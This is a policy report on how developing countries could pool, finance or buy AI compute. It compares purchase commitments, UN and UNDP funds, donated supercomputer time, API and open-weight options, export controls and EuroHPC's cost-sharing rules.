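Demand for compute is harder to forecast than demand for vaccines. A health ministry can estimate its need for measles vaccine from the number of births and the doses per child, but there is no similar data for compute. One researcher may need 50 GPU-hours and another 500,000, and either may change plans when a better open-weight model comes out. Shikoh Gitau's index for Africa is meant to forecast demand, but its method is unpublished, so a supplier could hardly base a contract on it. Waiting lists might be a better start. AISCA, a compute grant programme for Africans, had 306 applications from 22 countries on its list before its first cohort, though an alliance would still need to work out what jobs the applicants would run and how many GPU-hours those would take.

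GPU owners also have less reason to offer discounts than vaccine manufacturers do. Once a vaccine factory is running, extra doses are cheap to make, and a poor country that can't afford the full price would not have bought them anyway, so the manufacturer loses little by giving it a discount. But an owner who rents a GPU to a Kenyan university at half price cannot rent it to somebody else at full price. OpenAI's Ivy Lau-Schindewolf made a related point on Steibel's panel when she said the problem was not just unequal access, because "everyone needs more".

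COVAX, the global scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, is a closer comparison than Gavi's routine purchases because rich countries wanted the same scarce doses. Velasco and colleagues note that more than 80% of Pfizer-BioNTech's doses in the first year went through bilateral deals with high-income countries. A compute alliance that ordered the newest chips would similarly have to compete with companies that have far more money. It would do better with chips a generation or two old, or with a cloud company that needs a reliable customer in order to finance a new site.

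GPUs lose value as soon as faster ones appear, unlike vaccine doses, which keep their value until they expire. This is a serious problem for ITS Rio's idea of "compute bonds". If an alliance bought GPUs with bonds that donors repaid over 15 years, the donors would still be paying long after the chips had stopped being useful. Bonds would be better suited to the buildings, power lines and fibre, which last through several generations of chips.

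Co-payments are easier to apply to compute, but they could rise very fast. Suppose a country uses 100,000 GPU-hours at $4 each and pays 20% of the cost, or $80,000. If it later uses 500,000 hours at the same price and pays 60%, its bill will be $1.2 million, 15 times as much. A country's vaccine bill grows much more slowly because the number of children changes little from year to year. National income is also a crude guide to what a user can pay, since a well-funded payments company and a public university in Lagos would get the same discount.

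Finally, a start-up could resell its cheap GPU-hours, whereas a patient cannot resell an injection. An alliance would have to check who was running which workloads, and that kind of vetting can be slow, as India's platform shows.

### What a purchase commitment does to the price

A commitment lowers the price mainly by reducing the supplier's risk of idle machines. Suppose an African cloud company pays $60,000 for each installed GPU, as Cassava's budget implied, and another $5,000 a year for electricity, staff and maintenance. If it wants its money back in three years, each GPU must earn $25,000 a year. Leaving out interest and profit:

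price per GPU-hour = $25,000 ÷ hours sold per year

An H100 cost $13.55 an hour to rent in Africa in May 2026. At that price, the company breaks even if it sells 1,845 hours a year per GPU, or 21% of the total. If an alliance promises to buy 70% of the hours, or 6,132 a year per GPU, for three years, the break-even price falls to $4.08 an hour. To get the 2.5 million hours in Gitau's estimate, the alliance would reserve about 408 GPUs and pay $10.2 million a year. If a donor covers half the cost, users pay $2.04 an hour.

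| | Supplier's price per hour | User pays | Donor pays per year for 2.5 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, no subsidy | $13.55 | $13.55 | nothing |
| Subsidy only | $13.55 | $2.04 | $28.8 million |
| Three-year commitment only | $4.08 | $4.08 | nothing |
| Commitment and subsidy | $4.08 | $2.04 | $5.1 million |

A donor that subsidised today's African price would pay more than five times as much for the same result. A five-year commitment could in principle bring the price down to $2.77, because the company could spread the cost of the chip over more years, but it has no reason to charge that while other customers will pay more. Latam-GPT's cost estimate implied a price of about $4.10 for a newer H200, which is probably a better guide to what a supplier could get elsewhere.

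The saving disappears if too many hours go unused, as with the guarantee that Microsoft wanted from Kenya. If users take only half the hours, each hour used costs $8.15. Below about 30% use, renting by the hour at $13.55 would be cheaper. At 22% use, the rate on India's platform, the alliance would pay $18.53 per hour used.

Falling prices are another risk. If the market price started at $4.08 and fell by a quarter each year, a buyer who rented one year at a time would pay an average of about $3.15 over the three years, and the alliance would have locked itself into a bad deal. It could ask for a price that follows the market, or for the right to move to newer chips, but the supplier would charge for bearing the risk. A fixed price protects the buyer when chips are scarce, because rental prices can rise.

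The calculation also depends on whether African users really pay such a high price. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* reports that compute costs about the same across regions in absolute terms, which is hard to reconcile with $13.55 an hour unless the report is describing people who rent abroad. For jobs that can run outside the continent, the alliance would be competing with foreign clouds at around $4 an hour, and a commitment would save little or nothing. The subsidy would still matter, because the same price is a much larger share of African incomes. The GSMA puts the price of a GPU at 75% of Kenya's annual GDP per person, which must refer to a cheap card, since an H100 costs about 15 times Kenya's GDP per person.

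### The proposed UN fund

In September 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI recommended a global fund that would, among other things, give developers in low-income countries shared computing resources for training models. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on financing set out three options: a global fund, a platform to coordinate funders, and a mechanism to match in-kind donations with those who need them.

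In New Delhi in February 2026, António Guterres called for $3 billion for the fund. It would pay for skills and data as well as affordable computing power, according to a May 2026 brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. The 2025 report proposed that the fund guarantee every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". A tenth of the money would buy about 74 million GPU-hours at $4.08 each, enough to cover nearly 30 years of the African need that Gitau estimated. So far the $3 billion is a request, and there is no public sign that the fund has supplied any compute.

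The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The General Assembly set it up to discuss cooperation and share good practice, so it has no budget for GPU-hours. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists Guterres's four priorities there as capacity, safety, human rights and transparency. He also called for better access for the billions of people who cannot use AI, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). Neither report of the opening mentions a pledge.

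Matching donations in kind may be the quickest of the three options, because supercomputing centres can give away machine time without waiting for a $3 billion fund, and some already do.

### Donated machine time

UNDP and Cineca's offer of 1.5 million GPU-hours to African innovators is the largest known donation. Ten days after the offer was announced, Gitau was still describing negotiations over 1.5 million hours, according to Digital Watch's summary. These are almost certainly the same hours, and counting them twice would make the offer look larger than Africa's estimated need.

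By June the 130 start-ups in the programme had used GPUs on Cineca's supercomputer, Leonardo, and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026). One of them, Crane AI Labs, had used Leonardo to process Luganda, a Ugandan language. Some of the promised hours have therefore reached users, but UNDP has not said how many. *Bringing Africa's AI Innovators to Boulder*, from UNA Boulder, a local United Nations association in Colorado, repeats the programme's own count of 1.5 million hours "made available", which may include unused hours, and more than $3 million in compute credits.

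If the start-ups shared the hours equally, each would get about 11,500, enough to run one GPU for 16 months. Leonardo's GPUs are a version of the older A100, so the whole donation is equivalent to roughly 500,000 hours on an H100. Even so, each share is a lot of free compute for a small company. The call for applicants, published by Opportunities for Africans, offered 120 ventures a six-month programme from October 2025 to March 2026. A start-up can train a model in that time, but afterwards it needs GPUs every day to serve its customers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), recommends a public-interest compute strategy that covers inference as well as development.

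UNDP and the African Development Bank have a much larger plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which aims to raise up to $10 billion by 2035. At the launch in February, UNDP said the money would go to start-ups, data infrastructure and "regional data embassies", among other things. A data embassy usually holds one country's data in another country under the first country's law, so it could ease the legal problems of sharing a cluster across borders. In October a UNDP delegation visited the bank to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026), which suggests that delivery had not yet begun. UNDP has not specified any GPU-hours for the plan.

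The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) tried a similar approach earlier. The Swiss government set it up in January 2024 with universities, supercomputing centres and Data Science Africa, a network of African researchers. According to Swissinfo, it aims to match scientific projects in developing countries with supercomputers and AI experts. ETH Zurich (2024), one of the founders, named Switzerland's Alps and the European LUMI in Finland as machines the network could offer.

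ICAIN began with pilot projects on weather prediction for African farming, plant disease and humanitarian work, and planned to be fully operational by early 2025, according to CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts the LUMI supercomputer. The founders do not seem to have published how many GPU-hours they promised or how many the pilots used. Even a small allocation would be valuable, since one percent of LUMI's time would provide about a million GPU-hours a year. However, LUMI's chips come from AMD, so researchers might have to adapt software written for Nvidia's. ICOMP, another network in this field, does not seem to have published figures for hours promised or delivered either.

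Britain and Canada are paying for machines in Africa. On Steibel's panel, Alisson O'Beirne of the Canadian government announced $10 million from Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign Office for what the transcript calls an "equal compute network". At $60,000 per GPU, that would buy about 170 GPUs, several times the capacity of the five public machines in the Africa Compute Tracker's table. The same two funders run a £58 million programme that includes a planned cluster at the University of Cape Town, according to iAfrica. The university expects the cluster to be the continent's largest GPU cluster dedicated to AI research. It will probably be smaller than Cassava's commercial machine in the same city, since the whole £58 million would pay for about 1,300 GPUs at Cassava's cost.

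A machine in Cape Town could serve researchers for years, whereas the hours on Leonardo will run out. But once the grant ends, the university will have to find money for electricity and staff, and eventually for new chips. No GPU-hours delivered to users have been reported for either the network or the cluster. AISCA has not published a total for its grants, which are due to start in 2026 in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa.

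### The Oxford financing framework

Velasco and colleagues ask how donors should organise this kind of funding for low- and lower-middle-income countries. Their paper treats compute, data and algorithms as parts of one system, because GPUs are of little use without data and people who can build models. Most of the paper's lead writers work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

It divides development into three stages. In the first, a country builds basic facilities that earn little, so public loans and grants have to pay for them. In the second, it improves them, and donors can tie some of their money to results. In the third, working systems spread across the economy, and commercial investors can take over more of the cost. For compute, electricity comes before everything else. Velasco and colleagues recommend planning data centres together with new power supplies, or using small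 sites with their own solar, wind or hydro power until the grid improves.

A country would apply for money in four steps:

1. It prepares an investment case with a budget, targets and links to national priorities.
2. A board and independent experts check the technical quality, the ethics and the risk that a company or donor could capture the project.
3. The fund pays for the first 12 months, during which the country starts work and records its baseline.
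4. Reviewers look at the results, change the plan if necessary and release the next payment.

The rules for compute are stricter than anything in ITS Rio's draft. No donor would have more than 20% of the votes, and no vendor would receive more than 25%, presumably of the spending. Suppliers would have to bid competitively, the fund would publish contracts within 72 hours, and public dashboards would show how much of the capacity people were using. The dashboards would be cheap and would reveal idle machines like India's before anyone bought more.

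ITS Rio would give technology companies a place in the alliance's governance, as Gavi does with vaccine makers. But Velasco and colleagues write that drug companies' seats on Gavi's board helped keep pricing data opaque, and they expect the same danger if large technology firms dominate an AI fund. The more cautious design seems better, since an alliance can get technical advice from suppliers without letting them vote on what it buys.

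The vendor cap would be awkward for a small alliance. Splitting 408 GPUs among four cloud companies would leave about 100 with each, which would weaken the case for a bulk discount and limit the size of any single job. The cap is also impractical for chips, since Nvidia makes most of the chips researchers know how to use. The cap would work better for a fund buying thousands of GPUs in several regions.

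Velasco and colleagues do not think every country needs its own machines. They suggest that poorer countries start by digitising their most important datasets, testing local adaptations of existing models and getting compute through cloud credits or regional hubs. They also warn that large AI investments could take money from health and education, and note that prices may fall if countries wait. This advice fits the price example, in which a small group of users could save a lot without owning a data centre. It fits less well with the paper's stages, only the last of which mentions remote access to foreign compute.

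The framework is based on a comparison of nine existing funds, including Gavi and the Green Climate Fund. Velasco and colleagues describe its principles as hypotheses that still need testing on AI. Gavi has raised more than $23 billion with a board that represents many groups, but this doesn't show that the board's design brought in the money. Comparing these funds with ones that had collapsed would have been more informative.

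The 12-month first payment also conflicts with long purchase commitments. A country with one year of funding cannot commit to a three-year contract, so it would have to pay closer to $13.55 than to $4.08. The fund could solve this by signing the three-year contract itself and dividing the hours among countries. If one country failed its review, the fund could give its remaining hours to another.

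## Buying or downloading AI instead, and the risk of refusal

An alliance can spend donors' money on access to AI models instead of GPU-hours. Most people who want AI need a model's answers, which a country can get by paying for an API or by running a downloaded open-weight model on a few machines. Either option can start within days, without a treaty or a shared data centre, and for most uses gives better AI for the money than a pool of GPUs would. But a company or government abroad can refuse to supply the next model, and can sometimes withdraw the current one.

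### Falling prices and a gap of a few months

The price of AI of a given quality can fall sharply while governments negotiate a coalition. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of an Epoch AI report, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, an answer of the same quality would cost about 1/170 as much after two years of negotiation.

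The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter, and the fall slows to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5–10-fold a year. It also finds that the total cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, presumably because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. A ministry that always buys the newest model therefore probably won't see its bill shrink. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr said that AI companies use investors' money to sell at a loss, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy that could end.

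The best open-weight models are a few months behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Open models are also cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points and cost 60% as much.

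The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months. An earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Even ten months is short compared with the lag of Latam-GPT, a coalition project whose base model was nearly two years old when its weights were released.

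A country needs hardware to run the best open models itself. One of them, Ergo, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, it needs about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory, which takes two servers with eight H100s each. These would cost about $960,000 at the $60,000 per GPU that Cassava's budget implied. A government that cannot spend that much can rent a hosted copy. Epoch AI's data include Chinese open models running on the American hosts Fireworks and Together, and customers can switch hosts for a better price and keep using the same model.

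Small models need far less computing power. Crane AI Labs, the Ugandan start-up that used the Leonardo supercomputer, also adapted a Google model with only one billion parameters, according to the Atlantic Council. Mozilla describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

### What holds back AI use

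The evidence suggests that people in poor countries use AI less mainly because of obstacles more basic than the shortage of GPUs that pooling would address. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income ones, according to eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the UN's trade agency. Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption rises quickly but benefits remain unequal*, a report on Microsoft's data, puts adoption in the Global North at roughly double that in the South and notes that nearly half the world lacks the basics needed to use AI tools.

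Institutions matter too. In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, Kapur and Rosenberg draw on interviews, surveys and case studies of AI projects in the Global South to describe scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions. They argue that the gap between what AI can do and what it is doing matters more than frontier capability. The World Bank similarly expects the long-term gains to depend on infrastructure, skills and changes in how organisations work. A ministry with no digital records and no staff to check a model's answers would struggle whether it used a pooled GPU or an API.

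In a project in Sierra Leone, teachers ask an AI model questions over WhatsApp. Each reply uses less than one kilobyte of data, compared with about 2.5 megabytes for an ordinary web search, according to Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*. Mobile data is expensive for these teachers, so the service's low data use helped them more than a local data centre would have.

Compute still matters. eTrade for all lists it, along with connectivity, among four foundations that countries must invest in. Language is another obstacle, and adapting a model to a neglected language takes some GPU time. But the evidence supports spending on connectivity, skills and data before buying many GPUs.

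### What $10 million buys

Suppose a group of countries has $10 million to spend over three years and wants to answer questions roughly as hard as those in GPQA Diamond. It could buy 25 billion answers through an API at GPT-5.6 Luna's price. That is 227 for each of Nigeria's 110 million internet users, or about one every five days.

Renting GPUs is the next option. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The group could also buy GPUs. At $60,000 each plus $5,000 a year in running costs, $10 million would buy 133 GPUs and run them for three years.

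To compare GPU-hours with answers, suppose an open-weight model with 10 billion active parameters performs as well as Luna and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. At the 10^14 useful operations a second assumed earlier, one GPU produces 5,000 tokens a second, or 18,000 answers an hour.

| Use of $10 million over three years | GPU-hours used | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| API at 0.04 cents a question | none | 25 billion |
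| H100s rented at $2.74, every hour used | 3.65 million | 66 billion |
| H100s rented in Africa at $13.55, every hour used | 738,000 | 13 billion |
| 133 GPUs owned, 70% utilisation | 2.45 million | 44 billion |
| 133 GPUs owned, 22% utilisation, as in India | 769,000 | 14 billion |

Owning GPUs is cheaper than using the API only if the group keeps them busy more than about 40% of the time, because the group pays for the API only when people use it. A steady job such as translating school textbooks could keep the GPUs that busy, but a new public service with few users probably could not.

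Answer length makes a large difference. Many models reason at length before they reply, and at 5,000 tokens per answer the best GPU option would yield only 13 billion answers. The API would then yield more answers in every row, because Luna's price per question already includes its reasoning.

The table also assumes that prices stay constant. If the group spent a third of its money each year and the API price fell 4.7-fold a year, it would get about 230 billion answers. GPU owners would also benefit from some of that progress. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI fell six times faster than the price of compute, so most of the improvement must come from better models and software. An owner can download a better model every few months and run it on the same chips.

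The group would have to buy access to frontier models separately. This access costs far more per question than Luna, but the group could not run a frontier model itself, however many GPUs it had, because the developers do not sell the weights.

Unlike an API, GPUs can be used to train models, and 3.65 million GPU-hours would be enough to repeat Latam-GPT's continued pre-training about 40 times. GPUs also let a government keep its data, whereas Anthropic stores prompts and answers from its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for at least 30 days, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. But two servers may be enough to keep sensitive records at home, and one country can buy them alone. The strongest remaining reason to pool GPUs for everyday use is to insure against a supplier refusing to sell.

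### Models for selected customers

Anthropic offers its Fable models to the public but reserves Claude Mythos for customers it has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version is open to people who defend computer systems and to life scientists, who must apply through special programmes. The company had said an earlier version was too dangerous for general release because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

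Anthropic does not seem to have published a list of the countries where it has offered organisations access to Claude Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 the company announced access for 150 more organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, but declined to name them. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) reports that India was one of the countries, though organisations still had to pass security checks before they could use the model. No African or Latin American country has been named.

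Ten days after that announcement, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about three days. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned officials that users could bypass the models' safeguards, and officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

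Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 companies and institutions, which Fatimah (2026) describes as American in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. In September, access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to organisations in the United States, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026) on mythos.one, a personal website and therefore a weak source. It is not public whether Anthropic has let organisations in India or elsewhere in the Global South use version 5.2. VPN Central cites a Reuters report that leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Developing countries would have to negotiate to join such a scheme.

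Being shut out of Mythos does real but limited harm. When a company with access repairs a widely used program, the program's users in Lusaka get the repair too. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). But nobody abroad is likely to check a tax system that a Zambian ministry wrote for itself. The ministry could use an open model, but Barry estimates that it would be six or seven months behind on such work, and attackers might have something better.

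For most countries, the order against Fable 5 is the more worrying precedent because Fable was a general product. A clinic whose service ran on Fable would have lost it overnight. Anthropic later restored public access, and a customer could have switched to another company's model in the meantime. Switching would not work if the US government restricted all American developers at once, so a careful customer would keep an open-weight model installed and regularly test it as a replacement.

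### Limits on open releases

The supply of new open models depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with leading technology firms over the previous month about possibly restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including some not yet released (Potkin, 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*). Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, according to a Straits Times article with the same title (2026). The authorities wanted to protect national security, and American models such as Mythos had added to their concern.

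Shen (2026) reported the same week, in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that some analysts thought a policy change might be imminent. Ten days later, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that countries should encourage open source, which many took as a promise to continue the existing policy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called for security and control in the same speech, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

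There has been no public sign of a decision since then. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so China had not stopped the release of leading models by that date. Outsiders would find it harder to notice a partial limit, under which companies published a model but held back its most powerful features. No official order for such a limit is public either.

Companies also withhold models for commercial reasons. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although Alibaba has published the weights of other Qwen models. Mozilla's September ranking has a separate category for models whose developers had promised the weights but not yet released them. The risk also exists outside China. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against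 it.

A ban would not affect copies that users already had. If China stopped all releases, the best new open models would probably be American ones such as Ergo, and the gap to the frontier would widen from about three months to six. If the United States also stopped releases, users would fall another month behind every month. A coalition could then train its own model for tens of millions of dollars, but the result would probably be weaker than the Kimi weights its members could already have on disk. They would do better to use their GPUs to continue training Kimi on new data.

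### US rules on chip exports

Nvidia's chips fall under American export law wherever they are sold. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of both chips and models, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. India, the Gulf states and most of Africa and Latin America were in the middle tier, where each country could have imported about 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, plus small orders of up to roughly 1,700 that needed no licence. The rule exempted open-weight models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

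The Trump administration scrapped the worldwide licence requirement, although its text remains in the regulations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. That left in force rules from 2023 that require an export licence, meaning government permission for the sale, for advanced chips sent to certain groups of countries. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge, confirmed that the rules also require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

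The effect differs by region:

- India is outside the groups that the 2023 rules cover, so an Indian company can generally buy advanced GPUs without a licence. No national quota seems to be in force.
- Gulf buyers need approval. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In July 2026 BIS eased controls on other exports to the UAE but limited AI chips to approved entities, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).
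- Most African and Latin American countries are in the same position as India, again with no apparent quota. Embargoed countries such as Sudan and Cuba are exceptions.

These rules do not currently prevent a modest African pool. The 285 GPUs that Shikoh Gitau's estimate implies would have counted as a small order even under the stricter 2025 rule. Price is a more immediate obstacle. A B300 rented for about $10.85 an hour in November 2026, four times the October price of an H100, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

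The rules matter more to a coalition that includes a Chinese supplier. A Chinese cloud company would need an American licence to put Nvidia's chips in a Nairobi data centre. The US government has relaxed its policy on sales to China itself, and since January 2026 it has considered applications case by case for chips up to about the level of the H200 (Federal Register, 2026). A China-led cloud platform for BRICS members could therefore include Nvidia chips, but only with US permission.

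Owners of existing chips have some protection. BIS has told legitimate data-centre operators that, "until further notice", its May guidance does not require them to stop using or servicing their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS could withdraw this protection later. American chip policy has changed several times since January 2025, and a data centre planned today will need new chips in about five years.

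### Which refusals a coalition protects against

If countries with pooled GPUs lose access to a closed model, they can run an open model instead, provided they have one. But Anthropic could still refuse a Kenyan bank access to Mythos even if Kenya owned part of a cluster. Several countries could set up a joint cybersecurity centre and apply for access together. A centre with good security might be easier to vet than dozens of small organisations.

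| Refusal | A country that buys API access | A country that runs an open model on its own GPUs | A coalition with pooled GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer or government withdraws a closed model | Loses the model at once | Keeps its own model | Keeps its own model |
| Developers stop publishing new weights | Can still buy closed models | Keeps its copy, which falls behind | Keeps its copy and can afford more further training |
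| Washington stops selling advanced chips | No direct effect | Old chips keep running without replacements | Old chips keep running without replacements |

Pooling adds least in the case shown in the last row. A coalition buys the same chips as everyone else, so all its members would lose their supply on the same day. Adding some Chinese chips would spread the risk but require maintaining two sets of software. Buying spare GPUs early would gain some time but tie up money.

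Pooling can create a risk that members would not face alone. If an embargoed country joined, or a Chinese company owned the shared machines, an order that Kenya or Brazil could have placed without a licence might require one. Several signatories of the WAICO agreement, including Cuba and Sudan, would raise that problem. Members could avoid it by having an eligible country buy and own the GPUs, but that country would be accountable to the US government for who used them.

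## What the cases have in common and what a coalition needs to succeed

So far, none of the coalitions has given its members a large pool of GPUs. The table compares them as of December 2026, with Europe's joint supercomputing programme in the last row.

| Case | Form | Compute in use | Access added | Who pays | Who decides | Binding duty to supply compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAITRI | Machine time | None outside India | None | Nobody yet | Not settled | No |
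| WAICO | Programme led by China | None | None | Members, once the treaty is in force | Council, by two-thirds vote | No |
| BRICS cloud platform | Programme led by China | None | None | Not announced | Not announced | No |
| Nigeria's four-country proposal | Machine time | None | None | Not settled | Not settled | No |
| ATLAS Umoja AI | Shared data and expertise | No shared GPUs | None yet | Not published | The partners | No |
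| Latam-GPT | Jointly trained model | Cloud credits for about 20 GPUs | An adapted open-weight model | CENIA, CAF, Amazon, Microsoft | CENIA | No |
| ITS Rio's alliance | Purchasing | None | None | Donors and users, as planned | Not settled | No |
| UNDP and Cineca's offer | Donated machine time | Part of 1.5 million GPU-hours | Training for 130 start-ups | Donors | UNDP and Cineca | One-off offer |
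| EuroHPC | Facilities that members host | About 30,000 GPUs installed | Training of mid-sized models | EU and host states | Governing board | Yes |

Only Latam-GPT and the UNDP offer have used compute to serve people in several developing countries. Both used existing machines, and neither had to wait for a treaty between governments. The other arrangements have many members but no shared GPUs, probably because joining commits a government to very little.

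### How EuroHPC divides costs and machine time

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) shows what governments can do once they accept binding obligations. The EU set it up in 2018, and it had 37 participating states by March 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). Spending on its supercomputers and AI centres should reach about €10 billion for 2021–2027.

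The 2021 regulation that governs the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, published on EUR-Lex, links machine time to funding. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the largest machines, and up to 35% for mid-range ones. The host state, or group of host states, pays the rest. A 2024 amendment, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)29*, applies the 50% limit to machines built for AI.

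If an AI supercomputer costs €100 million over its life and the EU pays €50 million, half the hours go to users from across the EU and associated countries, and the host keeps the other half. If three states host it together, they decide how to divide their half. Public researchers can use the EU's hours for free, and so can small companies for innovation projects. Other commercial users pay market prices and can take up to 20% of the EU's hours.

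A country that wants to host a EuroHPC machine must show that its government will cover its share of the costs for as long as EuroHPC owns the machine. After winning a large or mid-range machine, a country must wait at least five years before competing for the next generation, which gives others a turn. The host must also send the board audited figures on the machine's use every year.

Developing countries could copy most of these rules, but they have no equivalent of the EU budget, so a development bank or a group of donors would have to provide the shared funding. The funder could pay for half of a cluster in Nairobi and open that half to researchers from every member country, while Kenya paid for the other half and kept it. A member too poor to buy machines would still have some access, and Kenya would not have to guarantee the whole site.

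### Applying for time

The wait depends on the size and purpose of the project. Researchers who want to test or develop code hear back within two weeks of a monthly deadline. Scientific AI projects have a deadline every two months and a one-month review. Large conventional projects have only two deadlines a year, and expert review takes four months, or six for the very largest.

LUMI has a faster route for companies, the "Fast Lane", which offers small firms up to 50,000 GPU-hours with approval within four working days. India's platform approves requests automatically only once a month and below 5,000 GPU-hours. A coalition could approve small requests within days and save expert review for projects that would use much of the machine's capacity.

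### What EuroHPC has and has not delivered

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) reports that EuroHPC had eight systems with 30,324 GPUs in operation by January 2026, and another 27,104 GPUs on the way. Since December 2021 it had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects. A node is one server, and many of EuroHPC's have no GPUs. The total counts time awarded, so it doesn't show how much was used. An evaluation quoted by the Council of the EU found the programme "particularly effective" at building infrastructure and giving Europeans access to it. In one competition, four start-ups won €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). Shikoh Gitau estimates that all of Africa needs less than a third of that many GPU-hours in a year.

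EuroHPC's AI Factories have been slower. These centres combine an AI supercomputer with data, training and technical support, mainly for start-ups and researchers. EuroHPC has chosen 19 of them, but in January ten were still waiting for new machines and six were offering older ones in the meantime. HammerHAI in Stuttgart was among the first to order a new system. It signed the contract in March 2026, about two years after the EU began to prepare the necessary change in the law, and planned to start operating in the second half of the year (EuroHPC JU (2026)). A coalition that has yet to agree on its rules should expect to take longer.

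*Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), by the European technology think tank Interface, describes a legal obstacle in Poland. The EU and Poland each pay half for the country's two AI Factories. The coordinator of one told Interface that start-ups can already use the EU's half for free, but that the Polish half needs a separate national scheme to comply with EU rules on state aid. Poland had not settled this by July, when neither factory was operating. A coalition should check national subsidy rules before it promises free GPU-hours, since this problem arose even in the EU, where members share a common legal system.

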